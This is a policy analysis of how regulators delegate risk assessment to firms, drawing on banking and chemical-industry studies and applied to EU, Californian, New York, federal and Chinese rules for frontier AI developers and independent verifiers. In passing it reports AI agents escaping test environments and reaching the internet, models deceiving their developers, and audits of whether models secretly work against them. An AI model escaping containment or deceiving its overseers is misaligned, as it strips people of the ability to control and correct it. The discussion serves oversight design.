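Bank regulators have tried giving firms even more discretion. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers default. Safer loans require less capital. For €100 million of ordinary business loans, a bank might need €8 million. If it can show that the loans are half as risky, it needs only €4 million and can use the other €4 million to expand.

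Under the older approach, regulators set the risk weights that determine how much capital banks must hold against their loans. From 2007, German banks could instead use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The change was meant to use banks' knowledge of their customers to match capital more closely to risk. In *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig examined individual German loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk.

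In a working-paper version, Behn and colleagues estimated that banks' own models put default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. If a model predicted that 20 of every 1,000 loans would default, 25 to 30 did. Banks adopted the models in stages, which let the researchers compare loans made under them with other loans. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans made under the models had higher default and loss rates but lower risk weights. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk.

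The study wasn't an experiment, and the banks that chose to build models were mostly large ones that may have lent differently anyway. The 2008 financial crisis could also have made honest forecasts look too optimistic, but honest mistakes wouldn't explain why banks that gained more from underreporting did more of it.

The reform seems to have made the banking system riskier, since Behn and colleagues found that banks' total credit risk rose. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets a bank's minimum capital as a share of its total assets, regardless of their risk. A bank can't lower this requirement with an optimistic model. But a safe loan then needs as much capital as a risky one, which gives the bank a reason to prefer risky loans. Using the leverage ratio as a minimum alongside risk-based rules reduces this problem.

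An AI developer that estimates the danger of its own model is in a similar position to these banks. If a low estimate allows an earlier release or weaker safeguards, the developer has a reason to choose assumptions that produce one. The equivalent of a leverage ratio would be a minimum level of security for all of its most capable models, whatever the result of its own risk assessment.

### An industry code without penalties

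In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole chemical industry for the failures of individual companies, and the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Its roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices.

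The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and nobody outside the company had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel persistent offenders but had not expelled any by the time of the first major study.

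In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Members didn't reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they reduced it more slowly. King and Lenox conclude that an industry can't easily regulate itself without explicit penalties. Peer pressure, shared values and advice on good practice were too weak to stop companies from joining without making much effort, though other scholars had expected them to be enough.

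A common code may even help a careless company hide. Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something about them from the differences. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the work to others.

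Companies chose whether to join the association, so the study can't prove that the programme slowed its members' improvement. Members may have had older plants or dirtier processes that were harder to improve. The pollution data also came from the companies' own reports. Still, if the programme had produced large improvements, they should have been visible.

The industry later strengthened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme that required outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. It later required outside verification of the management system too. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes usually have impartial checks and face a credible threat from government or campaigners. The nuclear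 industry's INPO had such a threat behind it. King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Voluntary programmes can also look more effective than they are. OSHA runs one for employers with good safety systems, and its members have far lower injury rates than the averages for their industries. But an employer needs a below-average injury rate to join. Levine imagines 100 average firms that adopt the programme's methods, which in this example do nothing. After two years, some have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members then appear to have improved because of the programme. A safety pledge that only careful AI developers sign could look successful for a similar reason.

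### Who gained from fixing the problem

Checks tended to work when someone independent measured the harm and the firm expected a bad result to cost it money. The reformed audits in Gujarat met both conditions for the dirtiest factories. The extra inspections also measured pollution independently, but too many found violations that the regulator wouldn't punish severely. German banks had a lot of money at stake, but the amount depended on their own estimates, which encouraged them to underestimate.

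There are two exceptions. California's inspections reduced injuries even though they were assigned at random within dangerous industries. Planning laws reduced toxic releases for a few years, even though some states, such as Massachusetts, didn't require factories to carry out their plans. In both cases firms could save money by fixing the problem. Levine estimates that one inspection in California saved an employer and its insurer between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. A visit or a plan may be enough when it draws managers' attention to a problem that is already costing them money. In Gujarat the smoke and waste water mostly harmed other people, and factories needed the threat of closure. AI developers would probably need a similar threat for safety work that mainly protects outsiders.

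### Counting harms that rarely happen

All of these studies measured common outcomes. Workers are injured every year, some borrowers always default, and anyone with the right equipment can measure a factory's waste water. Researchers could therefore detect fairly small changes in a few hundred firms, which they could not do with AI catastrophes.

Suppose that strict inspection cut a developer's yearly chance of a major accident from 3% to 1%. Researchers would need about 760 years of data from inspected developers and another 760 from the rest to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance. With five developers in each group, the study would take more than 150 years. If inspection instead cut the risk by 9%, the size of the effect in California, from 1% to 0.91%, each group would need more than 180,000 years of data.

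Researchers could count minor incidents instead, but the count can rise just because companies report more of them. Levine's testimony gives an example from the late 1980s, when OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large factories for keeping poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large factories then more than doubled, because the factories were recording injuries they had previously left out. Levine and colleagues avoided this problem by using insurance claims, which OSHA inspections gave employers no new reason to report. Few AI incidents leave a comparable record outside the company, so a rise in reported incidents after a new law could mean either that developers had become less careful or that they were reporting incidents they would previously have left out.

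It would be easier to test whether developers report their safety test results accurately. As in Gujarat, a regulator could have an independent laboratory repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of a model, without telling the developer which ones in advance. This would work for tests with repeatable results, such as how often a model helps with a specified cyberattack. It would work less well for a judgement that a model is safe enough to use inside the company, because two competent assessors might honestly disagree.

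With so few developers, an experiment might have to compare different tests or models within one company. But staff who know that someone may recheck one test could become more careful with all of them. There was some sign of this in Gujarat. After the colleges began rechecking factories under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked at one of them became more accurate. Such added care would be good for safety, but it would make the effect of rechecking look smaller than it was.

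Accurate test results are also a less direct measure of harm than accurate pollution readings. Less waste in a river is a benefit in itself, whereas a better score on a cyberattack test matters only if it makes real attacks less likely. Under the multitask model, a developer might improve its scores by neglecting dangers that nobody tests for. An experiment could therefore show that rechecking made developers' reports more truthful without showing whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

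## What AI laws and bills check and what they leave to the developer

Lawmakers wrote the first AI safety laws without evidence from experiments on AI developers, so the laws show what legislators were willing to require, often after bargaining with the companies, but not what reduces risk. The European Union, California and New York all require developers to write a safety framework and follow it. The framework sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. The EU can also examine the models itself.

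### How Europe's code works

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which currently means models whose training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties include testing the models, assessing and reducing their risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the models from attack and theft, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to carry out the duties. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

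A company that signs has to divide each risk into measurable tiers. For cyberattacks, one tier might cover models that can break into a small firm's network unaided, and the next might cover models that can break into a bank's. The company decides where the tiers lie and which safeguards each one needs. It has to include at least one tier that its model hasn't reached, leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, and go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

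CSET argues that setting these limits in advance stops a developer from adjusting them to suit a release. But a developer may revise its framework if it records how and why, and the Future of Life Institute found that four large developers had already weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. The Code also requires every framework to be at least "state of the art", so the Commission can judge a framework against those of other developers, not only against the company's own text. This comparison would be of little use if all the leading developers relaxed their limits together.

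The Code is much more specific about protecting model weights. Developers must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights to a stated strength, and check at least every six months who has access. A developer may use a different method if it achieves the same objective. Coglianese and Lazer's framework also supports rules on methods for protecting weights.

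For each relevant test, the developer must give the Commission at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the Commission can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test was like but are too few to check its result. If 2% of a model's answers were dangerous, five random samples would include at least one dangerous answer only about 10% of the time, while 200 would do so about 98% of the time.

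Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. SecureBio got a fifth of that with OpenAI's Astra. But a developer that looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any may proceed without them, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. Because the developer runs the search, the Commission would need to check how hard the developer tried.

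Outsiders will learn little from these documents because, according to CSET, developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances. The Commission receives the full framework, so the effect of these requirements depends largely on how the Commission uses it.

### What the Commission can inspect

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to check a developer's account against the model itself. The law, in the Commission's *Article 92*, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission can demand, including source code, model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, up to all the access the developer's employees have. The Commission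 can also make the developer turn off logging so that the company can't see what the Commission tests.

These powers allow much more than OpenAI allowed its outside assessors, who could not read the company's internal chat. But the powers cover access to models, not workplaces. The Commission can separately request documents, but it has no equivalent of the nuclear inspectors who can enter a control room unannounced.

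If an evaluation raises serious concern, the European Commission can require new safeguards. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law.

The European Commission plans to start with technical talks with developers, which it calls its "first tool of choice", and to use its formal powers where talks are not enough. In practice, this leaves more safety decisions to developers than the Commission's legal powers suggest. The threat of an evaluation may still make developers more candid in the talks, but only if they believe the Commission would carry one out.

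### The Commission's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic were the Commission's first major test. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

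Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is still assessing the replies, and it has not fined either company. The replies came about four months after OpenAI's disclosure in July, which is long enough for a developer to replace its leading model.

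The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so whether it covers the incidents is also in dispute. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing. But the Commission considers the Act applicable if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as the Commission says happened with Hugging Face.

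On this reading, the Commission can act on a containment failure only after the model has escaped. That is close to liability and has the same weakness, since action may come too late if the first escape is catastrophic. Bloomberg's sources suggest a wider reading, in which the escapes show that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their research. The Code supports that view for companies that signed it, because they promised to continue developing or using a model only if its risks were acceptable. The companies could reply that a voluntary code can't extend the law.

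### California enforces the developer's own promises

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies mainly to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these companies must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including danger thresholds, security and internal use.

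The law requires a developer to describe its approach to each subject, but not to adopt any particular approach. A developer could apparently comply by explaining that it seldom uses outside testers. Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of expert attacks on every new model and carries out 150, while another promises "appropriate testing" and carries out 20. The first has broken its framework, even though it tested more than the second, which may have complied. The law therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, although customers, journalists and rivals can notice vague language because the frameworks are published.

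The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The law doesn't give the office power to test models. The developer can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban on false statements may do more to discourage exaggeration than to encourage disclosure.

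Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face, so the break-in would probably not have counted unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

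Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those causing actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The bill's supporters also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. The reformed audits in Gujarat suggest that independent measurement would have been one of the most useful parts to keep.

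### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 mostly copied California's law, which leaves the specifics to developers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

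The New York legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have decided whether a risk was acceptable. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendments repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that lacks the ban. New York also dropped outside review, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states therefore removed some form of independent check that they had first proposed.

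Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will enforce the law, and Davis Wright Tremaine says the department has broad power to write further rules. Developers will pay for the office, which has no equivalent in California. If the department used its rulemaking power to specify what an adequate risk assessment contains, New York could end up with stricter regulation than California despite starting from almost the same text. The department is used to supervising banks and insurers, and would need to hire people who understand frontier models.

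### Self-policing or government review

The federal government leaves even more to developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints a board committee to make sure problems get fixed.

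Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The accord leaves open whether its steps could later become law. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord includes no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

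*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump also expects the companies to police each other. Nuclear operators' peer reviews are backed by shared accident costs and a strong regulator. The accord has neither, so it looks more like the early years of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. It improves on that programme by including outside auditors, though their value will depend on the terms each company agrees with them.

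The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the government test AI models through a Department of Energy programme. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

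The bill would require developers to take part in the programme but not to get a good result. A developer could release a model that did badly, but the government would know about it. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress. The bill would solve part of the measurement problem and leave the decision about how much risk is acceptable for later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give the government more power to intervene. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators working inside developers, and government authority to block risky training. Amodei also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A regulator could check a waiting period more easily than the quality of safety research.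 The wait would also apply to internal use. European officials say they won't regulate internal use during testing, and California monitors it mainly through developers' summaries.

### China tests what the public sees

China's government checks more before release than American states do, but it focuses on different dangers. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator. Officials also test services before accepting a filing.

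A 2024 technical standard, which a national standard has since replaced, shows how the government defines acceptable risk. It listed 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and invasion of privacy. A company had to test its model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permissible ones. The 5% limit stopped companies from passing with a model that refused almost everything.

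This rule on results works well for measuring common faults. A model that gave unacceptable answers 12% of the time would pass a random test of 1,000 questions only about 3% of the time. But a 90% pass mark is far too low for catastrophic risks, where one answer could be enough to cause the harm. A developer can also prepare a model for the kinds of questions in the bank. The 2023 rules also exempt research and models that a company doesn't offer to the public. China therefore takes more decisions away from developers without seeing much more of what they do internally.

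### Expertise, capture and secrecy

Supporters of delegation argue that developers know most about their own models. California's legislature gave the use of industry expertise as one of its reasons for SB 53, and signatories of the EU's Code agree that nobody has settled on the best safety methods. But expertise is a better reason to let developers propose safeguards than to let them decide how much risk other people should bear, because that decision depends partly on values and the developer has money at stake.

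A government can hire outside experts, as the European Commission plans to, but few organisations can evaluate frontier models and many of them already work for developers. When the Commission chooses an expert, it has to consider any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research, for example, would have to disclose its agreement with OpenAI. The Commission might have trouble finding anyone qualified if it rejected everyone with such a contract, but the evaluations would be less independent if it accepted them all.

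Critics of strict rules also worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to benefit themselves. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the accord's signatories already have all four layers of control, so turning the accord into law would mainly burden smaller rivals. It adds that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to keep competitors out. A high revenue threshold like California's would reduce this danger. SB 53's history suggests a different kind of capture, since its opponents won a smaller penalty and avoided independent audits. Legislators should be suspicious when the industry supports a rule that places no burden on it, but they shouldn't treat industry opposition as proof that a rule is good.

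Developers have good reason to protect their weights and research from leaks, and an inspector with a copy of the weights is one more target for thieves. For this reason, California limits access to reports on internal use and exempts them from public records requests. Regulators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to answer them. The Code therefore forbids signatories to train on outside evaluators' test runs without permission. Testing on the developer's own computers, with logging turned off, would protect both the weights and the questions.

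### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most of these laws apply to models based on the amount of computing power used to train them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies instead. A law could apply, for example, to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would cover how the company protects its secrets, supervises its staff and uses models internally, rather than certify one model at a time.

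Training computation is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a finished model use more computation when it answers. A company could also have several models just below the threshold. California has partly recognised the problem by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

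KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's Claude reached the internet because a testing partner, Irregular, had set up the test environment incorrectly. Examining the model would not have revealed that mistake, but examining how Anthropic managed its tests and contractors might have. Regulating the company would also reduce the "portfolio blindness" of audits that cover only the flagship model.

A spending threshold would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply by copying a larger one's methods. A regulator could cover such cases with a separate test for unusually capable models. Regulating the company also means judging its management, which the FAA and meat inspectors found much harder than checking a part or a temperature. Regulating companies makes most sense when regulators can spend months with each of a few large developers.

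### Penalties compared with the cost of the work

| | Who sets acceptable risk | Who measures | What the government can inspect | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developer, subject to challenge by the Commission | Developer and outside evaluators; the Commission if it chooses | Models, weights, code and documents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Developer | Developer | Reports and summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
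| New York, from 2027 | Developer | Developer | Reports, and whatever new rules add | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer and an outside auditor | Nothing | None |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Undecided | Department of Energy | Code, data and weights | At least $1 million a day |
| China | Government | Developer, then officials | Public services and filed documents | Penalties under other laws, and suspension of the service |

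The developer in the earlier examples could save $50 million a year by skipping safety work. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. At the maximum, it would take 50 violations to match the saving, or 18 under New York's law, which has larger fines for repeat violations. A large number of violations is possible, since California's attorney general counted 80 incidents in the lawsuit against OpenAI, but a court might treat many related failures as one.

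Raising California's maximum penalty back to $10 million would help only where the developer had promised to do the work. New York could close this gap if its new office has, and uses, the power to require work that developers leave out of their frameworks.

The EU's maximum fine is much higher. Under the 3% limit in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the company in the earlier inspection example could be fined $1.5 billion, enough to deter it even if inspectors seldom caught a lapse. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses to provide access or information, so hiding the evidence is risky too. But it has never fined an AI developer under these rules, and developers may reasonably expect it to start well below the maximum.

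Restricting a model could cost a developer more than a fine. If the same company, with $50 billion in yearly revenue, earned a fifth of it in the EU, a complete ban on sales there would cost it about $830 million a month, and its losses would exceed the maximum fine in less than two months. A ban on one model would cost less because customers could use older ones. The losses would continue until the company satisfied the regulator, as with the FAA's limit on Boeing's production. A ban would also hurt European customers. Bloomberg expects even the planned investigations to increase tension with the United States, so the Commission may hesitate to use its most powerful penalty.

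## Private verifiers and the question of who selects and pays them

A government can also have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) check AI developers, and oversee the IVOs itself. Developers still choose their own methods, but technically skilled outsiders examine the results. This works only if verifiers are willing to report problems at the companies they examine, but under most proposals those companies choose and pay them.

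### How the idea reached legislatures

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed a version called "regulatory markets". According to AI Frontiers, AI developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which governments would license and hold accountable for safety. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the private regulators would compete to find better ways of checking that developers stay within that limit. Competition could reward the regulators that check least, so the government would still have to measure the quality of their checks. But judging the methods of a few private regulators may be easier than judging every safety decision at every developer.

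Ball would make verification voluntary and reward it with protection from some lawsuits. He compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned his version into model legislation. It says philanthropists fund it and it takes no corporate donations. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in an analysis that Fathom, which sponsored California's bill on the subject, hoped to become a certifier. Fathom may know the subject well, but it had an interest in how strict the licensing would be.

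### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers above it in the table.

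| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
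| Very large | Over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO |

The yearly auditor checks only whether a developer followed its framework. The IVO also judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses internally. A developer that promised "appropriate testing" and did 20 hours of it might satisfy the auditor, but the IVO could decide that was too little.

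The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, a model worth $50 billion a year could pass with a 3% yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident, because the expected damage is $30 billion a year. The developer and its customers might get most of the benefits while other people bear most of the damage. Under Hadfield's plan, the government would decide whether such a risk was acceptable, but the bill's definition leaves much of that decision to the verifier.

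The IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the IVO another seven to judge whether that was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

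Developers would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Refusing could cost $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, far more than the $50 million that the developer in the earlier examples saves by skipping safety work. The section on verification lists no fine for rejecting a recommended fix, but later regulations could make some fixes compulsory.

An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had recommended the right fixes and the developer had ignored them. But it would be almost immune from lawsuits. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. Immunity may attract experts who would otherwise fear being ruined by one mistake. But it also means an IVO would lose little money through a careless check, whereas Alchian and Demsetz wanted the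 watcher to bear the losses from careless watching.

### Connecticut's pilot and California's two laws

States have moved faster, but with weaker versions. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut enacted a pilot programme in spring 2026 under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. An IVO's certification would help a developer in court but not shield it completely. Virginia settled for a feasibility study, according to PolicyRisk's *Joint Commission on Technology and Science; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations*.

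Only the liability shield in California's SB 813 failed, although AI Frontiers counts the whole bill as a failure. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out the successive drafts. Under an early one, the attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The state's chamber of commerce and its association of consumer lawyers both opposed that version.

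Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for IVOs but doesn't require any developer to hire one. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts might therefore count an audit in the developer's favour. An audit could also count against a developer that ignored its findings.

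Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may check whether AI systems comply with state law. They may not seek or accept a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft extended that ban to the 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to stop auditors from going easy on a future employer.

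Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws and to consider tougher ones. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines as May 2027 for the IVO criteria and December 2027 for the registry. In the order, Newsom also asked whether large developers should have verifiers on site.

The resulting report appeared in November. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on it, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and use. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed IVOs would carry out ongoing assessments and give the state their unredacted findings. They could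 do this from an office inside the company or through regular remote access.

These recommendations need new legislation, and Congress could block it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new auditing and verification duties on frontier AI developers. California would then have to rely on the federal system, in which developers choose their own verifiers.

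### What each level of audit can establish

A licence is little indication of how thorough a verifier's audits are. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Access | What it could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, plus information the company supplies | How that system behaves in the tests | Whether the company's account is complete, and whether it has riskier systems elsewhere |
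| AAL-2 | More internal documents, and interviews across the company | Whether the company's safety practices broadly match its claims | Whether the company is hiding something deliberately |
| AAL-3 | Full access to the models' internals over several years | Much more about all the company's systems and how it runs them | Whether a determined company could still deceive the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor about anything important | Whether an honest company has overlooked a danger |

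Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice. They recommend it for frontier AI generally, and they recommend AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. The access rules in the FRONTIER Act would probably support something close to AAL-2.

They also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a change to a model can make the findings misleading within days or weeks. A one-year certificate would suit a company's management procedures better than its models. If information is too sensitive to hand over, they suggest showing it to a few auditors on site or having an AI system summarise it. The summary is less reliable evidence if the developer controls the system that writes it.

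Several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and others work for Fathom and an AI insurance company. They know the practical problems of auditing better than most people, but their organisations could also gain from a larger market for it. The paper says that the two strongest kinds of auditing aren't yet feasible, which would be unlikely if it were written only to promote auditing.

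### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

OpenAI has made some progress towards this with four assessors, whose roles ITPro describes. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help to debug models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it resembles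 a contractor more than an inspector.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Employees who have followed a dispute at OpenAI may also hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem, regardless of who is right. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

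Anthropic's progress is harder to judge. It gave METR internal data for a report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but a report on one question is a narrower commitment than a standing team. Both companies also face a deadline under the White House accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

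### What goes wrong when developers choose

Evaluators describe pressure to be agreeable. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want to be let back in. Both remarks are about access at least as much as money, so an evaluator that charges nothing could feel the same pressure.

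The FRONTIER Act and both California laws address the conflict in some way. The federal bill and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on the result, but a verifier that expects to be hired again still has a reason to please its client.

Letting developers choose their verifier can do harm even when every verifier is honest. Suppose a state has licensed five verifiers, and each would wrongly approve a certain dangerous model 10% of the time. If the state picks one at random, the model has a 10% chance of approval. If the errors are independent and the developer can find out in advance what each verifier would conclude, it has a 41% chance of finding at least one that would approve the model (1 − 0.9⁵). A developer usually couldn't learn that much, but it could study the verifiers' published methods and hire the one whose tests its model was most likely to pass.

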